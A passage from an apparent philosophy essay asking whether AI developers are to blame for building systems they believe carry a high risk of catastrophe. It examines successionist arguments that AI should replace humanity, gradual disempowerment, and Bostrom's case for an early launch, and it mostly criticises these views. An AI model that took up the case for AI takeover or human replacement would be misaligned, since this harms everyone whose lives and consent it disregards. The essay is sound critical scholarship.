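Some people who are not successionists also support the first premise. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that an AI with no morally relevant difference from a human would deserve similar moral consideration. But giving AIs equal consideration is no reason to give humans less. It isn't acceptable to give your place to a stranger just because the stranger would get more out of life than you do.

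The premise about consciousness is far from settled. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of 67 experts on "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 65% chance that someone will create one by 2100 and a 20% chance that someone will do so by 2030. *Futures with Digital Minds* warns that its sample may include too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Even if someone builds a conscious machine, the AI that takes over might be a different system that feels nothing.

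The same experts disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall. Shiller simply assumes that we will be able to design minds without our vices. A company racing to release a product may have little control over whether its AI is happy, and may not know how to tell.

Whether AI would carry on what we value depends on the kind of AI. John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, draws on the idea of a "collective afterlife", in which our lives are meaningful partly because people will go on living after we die. He thinks artificial offspring could provide this too, but he has in mind successors with human-like lives, which would take much more than training on human writing. An AI could learn from every love poem ever written without caring about love, so the researcher at the New York symposium needs a further reason to think the human spirit would survive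 in the machines.

### Why inevitable does not mean good

Sutton has another argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four steps to the conclusion that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation controls the world, and there is no consensus on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
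4. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

All four are factual claims, and so is the conclusion that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, will take over. None of them implies that this would be good. Sutton accepted this in the interview, saying that some possible outcomes were good and others bad. But in *The future of AI*, a talk in February 2026, he went more quickly from the factual claim to a value judgment, describing AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and saying that, if so, we should embrace it with courage and pride.

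That step needs a moral premise, such as the claim that whatever the universe produces next is worth having. Patel gave a counterexample when Sutton suggested that we could choose to regard AIs as our offspring. If we knew the next generation of humans would be Nazis, Patel said, we would worry about handing them power, even though they would be our descendants.

Even if AI will inevitably replace humanity, developers can still affect when that happens and which AIs take over. A developer who builds a dangerous system this year therefore cannot justify doing so by arguing that some AI would have replaced us eventually.

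### Dying out and killing everyone

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines humanity dying out as each generation has fewer children, though anyone who wants children is free to have them. The last humans would have one another and their artificial descendants for company. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than "imposed on people", and called this a very important point.

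This is very different from what our successionist accepts. The developer goes ahead despite a 20% chance of a catastrophe for people who never agreed to the risk. If that catastrophe is AI killing everyone, neither Shiller's argument nor Sutton's remarks support the decision.

AI could also displace humans without violence or human consent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of this work, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people. Anyone who keeps humans involved may lose out to competitors who don't. The result could be a world that nobody chose, even if each person freely chose to use AI.

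Torres thinks even a promise to keep humans alongside their successors would probably fail, because once more capable beings ran the world, biological humans would have no useful role but would still take up resources. This prediction could be wrong, since successors who cared about us would have a reason to keep us around. But a developer who relies on that possibility needs grounds for thinking that the successors will care.

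Torres also objects, without citing a poll, that nearly everyone on Earth would refuse to be ruled by AI. Sutton answers worries about control by saying that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments. That may be true, but having little say over those things doesn't amount to agreeing to be succeeded by AI. Sutton's wish for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people can consent to something only if they could refuse it, and he thinks nobody can stop this.

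### Three views of human extinction

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about how bad the end of humanity would be. Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and uses the distinction to sort philosophers into three groups.

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so it would not be bad for humanity to end because everyone freely decided not to have children. Torres mostly accepts this view and thinks a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible.

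Further-loss views add that extinction is bad for another reason, such as the loss of all the happy lives, art and science that could have followed. Derek Parfit thought that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, because only the first would end humanity's future. Pro-extinctionists believe that a world without humans would be better than one with them. David Benatar believes this because he thinks existence always harms those who exist. Most pro-extinctionists, including Benatar, still condemn killing people to bring about extinction.

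| | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses to have no children, and nothing replaces us | Not bad | Very bad | Better than continuing |
| Everyone chooses to have no children, and flourishing AI follows | Not bad | Depends on how much the AI carries on | Depends on what was wrong with human existence |
| AI kills everyone and flourishes | Very bad | Very bad, even if the AI makes up for the lost future | The killing is very bad, though the absence of humans is an improvement |

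Successionists fit awkwardly into this scheme. If existence harms anyone who can suffer, as Benatar thinks, filling the universe with conscious machines would be a disaster. Faggella, by contrast, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and argues that we should let AI take over if it can spread the flame further. This is closer to a further-loss view, because he would presumably mourn the end of consciousness, even though he doesn't think it has to continue in humans.

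We set L, the badness of a catastrophe, at 1000. Suppose the catastrophe is AI killing everyone, with 100 of the 1000 coming from the deaths and suffering and 900 from the lost human future. Both the total and the split are invented. If p is 0.2, B is 1, and only L is in dispute, the developers' rule permits going ahead only when L is below 4.

Someone with an equivalence view drops the 900 and keeps the 100. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 100 = 20, against an expected benefit of 0.8, so this developer should stop. A further-loss theorist who thinks flourishing AI would fully compensate for the lost human future gets the same result. To bring L below 4, a developer must either give almost no weight to killing everyone or believe that the AI's future would be enough better than ours to offset nearly all of the 100.

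A developer can therefore be indifferent to whether humanity continues and still have a decisive reason not to build the system. To count humanity's replacement as no net loss, a successionist must also believe either that the deaths hardly matter or that benefits to future machines can compensate for killing people now.

### Valuable to whom?

Samuel argues that things are always valuable *to* someone, not from some "cosmic vantage point", and that "we're valuable to us". On this view, it makes no sense to say that the universe would be better off with AI in our place, because the universe has no interests.

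A successionist can accept that value is always value to someone. If the AIs were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them, just as ours are to us. Samuel's objection then depends on whether we may favour our own species. Page would call that a prejudice, but humans might be entitled to put humanity first, just as a mother can put her own child first without believing that other children are worth less.

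Shiller acknowledges this attachment but doubts that anyone can find a weighty justification for it. His opponents can answer that love for particular people doesn't need one. Both sides could know everything about the machines and still disagree about whether it is permissible for us to prefer ourselves.

Samuel also accepts that humans will probably look very different in a thousand or a million years, so she doesn't think we can defend humanity by insisting that it never change. A successionist could press her on how much change we should allow before our descendants no longer count as us. But slow change that each generation helps to choose is easier to defend than a sudden replacement that most people would refuse.

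### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit has also suggested why successionism spreads. People who build AI usually know the argument that it could end in disaster, but they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. He argues that ideas that relieve this tension tend to spread whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves it by presenting the feared outcome as an achievement and AI developers as its heroes. It can build on familiar beliefs, for example that humans are cruel, that our moral concern should keep expanding, or that nobody can stop progress.

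Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but this explanation doesn't show that it is false. A convenient belief can be true, and some people reach successionism through long and serious thought.

Why a developer holds this belief matters more for blame. If they believe in replacement only because it relieves their guilt, the belief is sincere but not honest in Arpaly's sense, and it may even be a cover belief. One test is whether the developer keeps the belief when it becomes inconvenient. A developer who really thinks that better minds should replace us ought to accept a rival company's AI doing so, if that AI would live well. If they object that only their own company can be trusted with humanity's future, they seem to care about something besides the quality of the successor.

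Kulveit also argues directly against replacing humanity now, because we don't understand consciousness or value well enough to make an irreversible choice, and a wiser humanity could decide to hand over to AI later. Our ignorance should worry successionists by their own standards, because replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing would destroy what they hope to spread.

They might reply that waiting deprives the successors of good lives. If the successors' civilisation would last a billion years at a steady level of wellbeing, waiting 50 years to study machine consciousness would lose one part in 20 million of its total value. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an empty replacement by more than about one in 20 million. This calculation leaves out the danger that a war or a pandemic destroys civilisation in the meantime, which is the strongest reason a successionist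 could have to hurry. To justify hurrying, a developer would need evidence that this danger is greater than the risk of getting the replacement wrong.

### The moral belief that remains

Faggella's and Shiller's arguments both depend on AI being conscious, which is a factual question. Suppose the facts are as the successionist hopes, and the AIs will be conscious, flourish and care about much of what we care about. Two moral questions would remain. The first is whether it matters that the future belongs to humans. The second is whether anyone may bring about a better future by killing people, or by taking a large risk of killing them, without their agreement. The successionist in the table answers no to the first and yes to the second. This developer would give the same answers even if the machines felt nothing, and does not require the future to be better.

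The belief that humanity's continuation doesn't matter in itself might well be true. Equivalence theorists accept it, and it is hard to say who would be wronged if humanity's end were painless and freely chosen. If the belief is true, a developer who helped bring about such an end would need no excuse.

The belief that it is acceptable to kill everyone to make room for better minds has far less support, and even Shiller and Sutton don't defend it. But it follows from a simple form of utilitarianism, according to which we should produce as much wellbeing as possible, no matter whose it is. Some philosophers estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people over its history. On this theory, the deaths of about 8 billion humans would matter very little by comparison. Many people take this as a reason to reject the theory, while a committed utilitarian might reply that our intuitions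 are unreliable for such large numbers.

If the utilitarian is right and the machines would flourish, a developer who accepts the risk for their sake may be justified. If the developer is right only that our species need not last forever, they have still wrongly risked the lives of everyone now alive.

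## Developers who accept a high risk of catastrophe

The risk-accepter in our table puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and goes ahead because they think success would be good enough to justify the risk. Several prominent people in AI have given similar estimates and kept building. Some of them hope their work will lower the risk, so the fact that they continue doesn't show that they find the odds acceptable.

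### High estimates from people who keep building

In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In an interview that year he said AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. The interview remark sounds half-joking, and the greatest threat to humanity could still be a small one.

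Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction.

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and was talking about future AI without proper safeguards. If the figure applies only when safeguards are missing, his overall estimate could be lower. But he also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, so he can hardly be counting on those safeguards.

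Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Both men fear that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left while Hubinger stayed to work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. We therefore can't infer what someone thinks is permissible from their high estimate of the risk alone.

Amodei is still developing AI, but he doesn't defend the present level of risk and now argues that the industry is moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. He nevertheless called for companies to slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed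 principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

A developer with a high estimate of the risk might give any of four reasons for continuing: others will build the technology anyway, its benefits outweigh the risk, people alive today will die without it, or developers don't need the consent of the people at risk. The claim about rivals is factual, and the claim about consent is moral. The other two are mixed, because they depend both on what AI can do and on how to weigh some people's interests against others'.

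### "Others will build it anyway"

Amodei has long relied on this argument. He writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable" in a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Suppose several companies are racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 22% if a careful developer stays out and 20% if that developer joins. If the loss from a catastrophe, L, is 1000, the expected loss is 220 if the developer stays out and 200 if they join. A developer who fully agrees about how terrible a catastrophe would be should therefore join, even if they don't believe a 20% risk is acceptable.

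Suppose the belief is false, and the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, raising the risk from 20% to 22%. The developer has made things worse because of a factual mistake about the effect of their own work. They probably pass Harman's test, because joining would have been permissible had the belief been true. So a developer who puts the risk at 20% can have the same kind of excuse as the doubter who puts it at one in ten thousand.

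Some people would say that joining is wrong even if it lowers the risk. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who opposes chemical weapons but could take a job developing them, knowing that a more zealous chemist will get it if he refuses. If only the consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for their own actions. A developer who wrongly rejects Williams's view has made a moral mistake as well.

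Every company in a race can argue that stopping alone would achieve little because the others would continue. If five companies would each stop provided that the other four did, each may be right about this, but their five decisions to continue produce the race that they all give as their reason. How good an excuse each company has therefore depends partly on whether it tried to get the others to stop.

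Amodei's September essay was an attempt of this kind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that both Altman and Musk responded favourably. Rivals who say they welcome a slowdown may still race in private, but after such a response a developer can no longer just assume that they will refuse to slow down.

Karpf also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Setting the pace is harder to justify than keeping up with others. Amodei answers that a successful and careful company can get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". A company near the front probably does have more influence on its rivals, but it also puts more pressure on them to hurry, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

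In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk from building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This seems right, but it makes developers more responsible for the risk. If a company could reduce the risk from 20% to 10% by waiting two years but launches now, it has chosen to impose the extra ten percentage points of risk.

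### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks how much risk would be too much. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, who sensibly refuse. Häggström compares this with Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, then OpenAI's next model. The benefits of a new model are far greater than five minutes saved, but the release could endanger eight billion people, and Altman has asked almost none of them.

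Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing the street has some minuscule chance of setting off a global disaster. But he calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't think this settles whether such a risk is acceptable, because philosophers disagree about whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. That problem doesn't arise with a 20% risk, which amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, about as many people as now die from all causes in 26 years.

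The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. He puts his own at 2%. The Faust parameter is the limit on p in the developers' rule, so the risk-accepter's is 25%.

Two people can have different Faust parameters without disagreeing about morality. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because he thinks many other things threaten to destroy humanity and AI might save us from them. Suppose we have a 5% chance of wiping ourselves out without AI, and AI would remove that danger but add a 2% risk of its own. Then even someone who thinks extinction is incomparably bad should agree to build it, because it would lower the overall chance of extinction. If the other dangers are much smaller than Aaronson believes, he has made a factual mistake.

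Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. The risks may not be independent, since developers can learn something about the next release from a safe one. But a developer who tolerates 2% should say whether the 2% covers one model, one company or the whole path to superintelligence.

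People may also find it easier to picture AI's benefits, such as a cured patient, than extinction, which remains an abstract number. *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (Mudd, 2026) draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that humans can make things whose effects they cannot imagine, a problem he called the "Promethean gap". A developer might sincerely agree that killing everyone would be terrible and still give it too little weight when deciding. That is hard to classify as ignorance, because the developer already has the right belief.

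### Bostrom's argument from life expectancy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, has published the most detailed case for accepting a high risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die each day.

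He considers only people who already exist, an approach known as a person-affecting perspective, and asks how superintelligence would change their life expectancy. Without it, he gives the average person another 40 years. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence now kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

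(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The calculation applies the developers' rule, using years of life as the unit. The average person loses 40 years in a catastrophe and gains 1,360 from success, so the loss (L) is about 3% of the benefit (B). The risk-accepter, who sets L at three times B, is far more cautious.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on the 1,400 years, which is a prediction about medicine. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives results for a gain of only 20 years. The acceptable risk then falls to 33%, or to 67% if life after superintelligence is twice as good. A 20% risk would still be acceptable in either case.

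Developers can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% now and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year brings it down to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But in Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to enjoy the benefits. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the best delay is only about eight months. If research halves the risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years, by which time the risk is about 3%. If research makes no progress, launching immediately is best in the model even when the risk is 95%.

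Bostrom also tries giving less weight to each additional year of life, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. This makes longer waits worthwhile but doesn't overturn the result. Giving priority to people who are badly off favours launching sooner, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper more bluntly in *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ends "so we should go for it".

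The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. Everyone in the model has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. At the lower death rate, a short delay does about a third as much harm, so it makes sense to wait longer than eight months.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to save these people. Bostrom notes that more limited AI systems or ordinary medical research could produce treatments for ageing. He thinks it might be reasonable to delay superintelligence for 50 years if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. A developer who says that people will die without superintelligence is therefore also predicting that neither limited AI nor ordinary research will save them in time.

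### If future generations count

Bostrom leaves future generations out of the model, but he notes that very long delays could be best if we count everyone who might ever live and the delays make extinction less likely.

The timing calculation can be adapted to show how large the difference is. If nearly all the people who matter have yet to be born, the deaths of people now alive hardly affect the total. The main cost of waiting is that something else might end humanity first. Call the yearly chance of this h, and let r be the rate at which safety research reduces the risk from AI. Waiting is worthwhile until that risk has fallen to

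h / (h + r)

Suppose h is 0.001 and the risk falls by a tenth each year, so r is about 0.105. The formula then gives a risk of about 0.9%, which would take 29 years to reach from 20%. Someone who counts only existing people would launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly suggests that some risk is reasonable even for humanity as a whole. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, and warned that people who care only about their own survival could rationally accept even higher risks. A developer who wants to live for centuries and one who cares about the next million years could therefore choose launch dates decades apart after reading the same safety report.

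Even someone who counts only existing people might object to Bostrom's result, because existing people care about what happens after they die. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that the model measures people's wellbeing and ignores most of what they want. For example, it gives no weight to his own concern for future generations. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their children and grandparents, but only for relatives who are already alive, and he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

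Readers of the forum version argued over how much people care about the distant future. One pointed out that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Another cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in a straightforward way did not find extinction uniquely bad. A survey can't settle whether we owe anything to people who may never exist, because that is a moral question, unlike the factual question of how much people care.

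### Imposing the risk without consent

Häggström also complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". The omission stands out in a comparison with surgery, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. A developer would be taking the risk on behalf of eight billion people, whose interests conflict by Bostrom's own account. An 80-year-old with cancer may have good reason to accept a 20% risk that a healthy 20-year-old has good reason to refuse.

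Häggström accepts that requiring every individual's consent would stop almost all large projects, and would have prevented much of the technological progress that made people richer. He proposes collective consent instead. In his 2025 paper he calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

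A defender of Bostrom can reply that nobody has consented to waiting either. A dying person who would take the gamble has not agreed to forgo a possible cure so that others can stay safe. On this view, every choice imposes something on people who object, and the fairest choice is whichever gives people the most life.

But killing people is different from failing to save them. A surgeon may not kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients, even though more people would live. If a launch goes wrong, the developer will have killed people who would otherwise have lived for decades, whereas waiting leaves the sick with the illnesses they already had. Bostrom counts a lost year of life the same in both cases. Someone who thinks killing is no worse than letting die will find this reasonable, and no fact about AI could prove them wrong.

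A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it would not mean that everyone at risk had consented. If 60% of people voted to accept a 20% risk of extinction, the other 40%, more than three billion people, would face it against their will. Häggström would presumably answer that democracies impose smaller risks in this way all the time, but whether a majority may also risk everyone's lives is a further moral question.

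Häggström thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, and some people would surely take the deal. A developer who sincerely but wrongly believed that most people would take it would be making a factual mistake. But that belief is easy to check, so a developer who relied on it without asking anybody would have neglected a basic procedural epistemic obligation.

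Developers who say that consent is unnecessary can't offer this excuse. Suppose one of them knows from polls that most people would refuse, but thinks their refusal doesn't matter because they would be better off on average. If consent is required, this developer's mistake is purely moral.

### Catastrophes and delays that nobody can undo

Launching superintelligence too early and waiting too long are both mistakes, but humanity can correct only the second. If we wait and superintelligence turns out to be safe, we can still build it, but nobody can try again if it kills everyone.

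Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The people who decided to go ahead with the test didn't know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

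Bostrom can reply that a delay is also irreversible for everyone who dies during it. He also lists many ways a pause might go wrong. It could drive the work to less careful countries, require oppressive enforcement, or let faster chips pile up so that progress is explosive when it resumes. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

Some of these predictions may prove correct, but even a ban meant to last forever would leave people alive who could repeal it. That matters most to someone who counts future generations, since they could benefit from a repeal that came too late for us. For someone who counts only existing people, there is little difference between a ban that lasts a century and a permanent one.

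### Disagreements that would survive agreement on the odds

Suppose that all developers come to accept the same probabilities. The risk is 20% today, safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, and rivals will wait if asked. A developer who was building only to stop less careful rivals from getting there first no longer has a reason to hurry. The others could still reach very different decisions:

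| What the developer gives weight to | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | After 8 months | About 19% |
| The same, but each later year counts 3% less than the one before | After 2.6 years | About 15% |
| Everyone who might ever live, with a yearly chance of 0.1% that something else ends humanity | After 29 years | About 0.9% |
| The agreement of most people | Once a majority agrees | Whatever the majority accepts |

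The first two rows use Bostrom's model, and the third uses the adapted formula. These developers are all right about the odds, but they disagree about whether future people count, how much a year of life in the distant future is worth, and whether anyone may impose the risk without agreement. They might also disagree about whether killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

Even if we knew the chance of catastrophe, some factual disagreements would also remain, such as whether success would give people another 1,400 years of life or another 60, and whether most people would accept the gamble if asked. A developer who launches at a 19% risk of catastrophe because they overestimate what medicine will achieve has made a factual mistake, even though they estimated the risk correctly. A developer who would launch at that risk whatever medicine achieves, because they think they don't need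 anyone else's agreement, has made a moral mistake.

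## The argument that moral ignorance excuses as well as factual ignorance

The successionist and the risk-accepter both know that the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and both go ahead because of a moral belief we assume is false. Rosen holds that this belief excuses them if they are not to blame for having it. He also thinks people are very rarely to blame for their moral beliefs, and his argument for this would excuse a great many ordinary wrongdoers.

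### From the act back to the ignorance

Rosen (2004) describes a surgeon who orders a transfusion of type A blood for a patient with type B. She has the blood type wrong because she forgot to double-check the chart. She acts from ignorance, so on Rosen's principle she is to blame for the order only if she is to blame for her ignorance.

People can't choose what to believe. A belief, in words that Harman quotes from Rosen, "simply happens in me or to me". People can therefore be to blame for a belief only through something they did or failed to do earlier. The surgeon breached a procedural epistemic obligation by failing to check the chart. For Rosen, these obligations don't include an obligation to arrive at the truth.

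It never crossed her mind to check the chart, so at that moment she was also ignorant that she should. By the same principle, she is to blame for not checking only if she is to blame for some still earlier failure. Perhaps she knew she was forgetful and should have asked a colleague to remind her. If she realised she should ask and didn't bother, she is to blame for what followed. If it never occurred to her, we have to look for an even earlier failure.

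According to FitzPatrick's (2008) reconstruction of the argument in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, the search can end in blame only when it reaches something the person did while fully believing they should not. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia, from a Greek word for lack of self-control. Rosen concludes that every blameworthy act is either akratic in this sense or the result of an earlier act that was.

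To act akratically, a person must believe that they should not do the act all things considered, and believing only that it is morally wrong is not enough. In Rosen's example, Bill knows that telling his wife a self-serving lie is wrong, but he learned as a child, through no fault of his own, to give morality too little weight. After careful thought he decides that his own interests matter more, and he lies. Rosen thinks Bill also acts from ignorance, and that his wife should regard the lie as "a perfect manifestation of practical rationality". Rosen extended the excuse to cases like Bill's only tentatively in 2003, but his 2004 argument relies on that extension.

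But akrasia does not require knowledge. In a 2008 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Rosen imagines Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not know that the powder was arsenic, but he is as much to blame as if he had known. Similarly, if launching was wrong, a developer who believed it was wrong because of a bad argument, and launched anyway, could not plead ignorance.

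### Zimmerman's argument from control

Michael Zimmerman reaches the same conclusion by starting from the idea that people are to blame only for what they control. Alvarez and Littlejohn set out his argument using a woman called Agnes:

1. Agnes did something wrong without knowing it, simply because she did not believe it was wrong.
2. She is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for the ignorance in which she did it.
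3. She is to blame for something only if she controls it.
4. So she is to blame for the act only if she controls her ignorance, directly or indirectly.
5. She does not control her ignorance directly.
6. So she is to blame only if she had direct control over something else that could have cured her ignorance.
7. There was no such thing.
8. So she is not to blame for the act.

Most people could have read another book or asked a friend, so it seems false that nothing could have cured their ignorance. But Agnes isn't blameworthy for failing to read a book just because she could have read it. If she saw nothing wrong with not reading it, the argument applies again to that omission, and we have to look for something earlier for which she is to blame.

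The philosopher James Montmarquet disputes the claim about direct control. He compares forming a belief to whistling. Someone who controls how carefully they whistle also controls the whistling, so someone who controls how carefully they form a belief should also control the belief. Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action, whereas a belief is a state that may or may not result from taking care. His reply applies to the successionist, who could take great care and still find the same conclusion convincing. According to a book review excerpted by Philosophy News, Zimmerman still defends his view, which he calls "pretty radical".

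### The slaveholder and the capitalist

Rosen's best-known case of blameless moral ignorance, from *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), is a Sumerian lord who buys and sells debtors and prisoners of war, forces them to work and splits up their families. The lord knows that slavery is a terrible fate, but everyone around him accepts it, and nobody has ever given him an argument against it. Rosen thinks that only a moral genius could have seen that slavery was wrong. The lord may have reflected as carefully as we could reasonably ask, and in that case we should not blame him.

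The lord could in principle have worked out that slavery was wrong, just as mathematicians before Andrew Wiles could have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Rosen argues that neither the lord nor the mathematicians were at fault for failing to do so. He contrasts the lord with Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves at a time when the case against slavery was well known.

Rosen's other main example is a ruthless capitalist in our own society. He regards his business methods as "permissibly aggressive" when they are in fact "reprehensibly ruthless". Unlike the lord, he can hear from critics whenever he likes. Rosen thinks the capitalist could still be blameless if he reflected carefully and got a hard question wrong, or if a bad upbringing left him with values that his best efforts could not correct. The developers are much more like the capitalist than the lord, because people have published objections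 to both of their views.

### Why Rosen doubts that we can tell who is to blame

If blame requires akrasia, we need to be able to recognise it, and Rosen doubts that we can. It is easy to confuse with what he calls ordinary weakness of will, in which a person judges that they should not do something but then loses confidence in that judgement and changes their mind. FitzPatrick gives the example of Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who falsified data. Poehlman told a court that this had come to seem right to him because people in his lab depended on grants for their salaries. If that was true, he was not acting against his judgement when he falsified the data.

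Suppose a developer resolves not to launch a system until it passes a safety test, then decides on launch day that the test was too strict and launches anyway. The developer may have acted against their better judgement or may really have changed their mind. Rosen thinks we can never be confident which of these happened, even in our own case, so we should suspend judgement about blame.

FitzPatrick finds this the easiest part of the argument to reject. He often knows, while eating a large bowl of ice cream, that he should not be eating it. Guilt during an act and an honest confession are both good evidence of akrasia. Hiding the act is weaker evidence, because Poehlman could have hidden his changes only to avoid objections from others. Robison (2018), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, also rejects Rosen's scepticism, though he grants that blame requires akrasia.

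Another worry is that akratic failures to inform oneself may be rare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Zimmerman and Neil Levy, another defender of the argument, think they are, because people seldom conclude that, all things considered, they ought to investigate something now but don't do it. FitzPatrick thinks such failures are common, and mentions people who know they should check their brakes or test their house for radon and never get round to it.

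We can apply the argument to the successionist and the risk-accepter without settling this. Both sincerely believe that going ahead is right, so their decision to launch is not akratic. On Rosen's argument, they are to blame only if they acted akratically in forming or keeping their moral views.

### What a blameless developer would have read, asked and answered

Rosen does not expect people to take every possible precaution. If Ed wandered onto private land, he should have looked out for signs, but he didn't have to search the land records before his walk. Rosen thinks people must take more care when more is at stake. He suggests that President Truman may have been blameless for bombing Hiroshima, even if it was terribly wrong, but only provided he weighed both sides as carefully as such a grave decision required. Rosen adds that an expert trusted with a high-stakes decision may be at fault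 for not knowing something extremely hard to know.

A developer who is about to risk eight billion lives is in Truman's position rather than Ed's. Someone who merely defends successionism over dinner can get away with having read one side. At a minimum, the two developers would have to do something like this:

| | Successionist | Risk-accepter |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Shiller's case for replacement, and Torres's objections | Bostrom's case for launching early, and Häggström's objections about consent |
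| Ask | People who want humanity to continue why they want it | People who would refuse the gamble why they would refuse |
| Answer | Why would the deaths of everyone alive count for nothing? | Why would a catastrophe be only three times as bad as success is good, and why may I impose that risk on people who refuse it? |

Neither developer has to reach the right answer. Harman imagines a businessman who is troubled when his brother calls his methods ruthless. He discusses the criticism at length with his brother, talks to other people too, and concludes that the economy does best when companies maximise profits, even though some people always get hurt. She thinks he is wrong but has met all his procedural obligations. A successionist could have a similar conversation with a worried brother and come away just as convinced.

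The successionist would find it harder than the businessman to get this far. Plenty of people defend aggressive business, but not even Shiller defends killing everyone to make room for better minds. A careful successionist would notice that hardly anyone who has thought about the question agrees with them, and would therefore check their reasoning again. This disagreement could not be decisive, because the first people to condemn slavery were also in a small minority.

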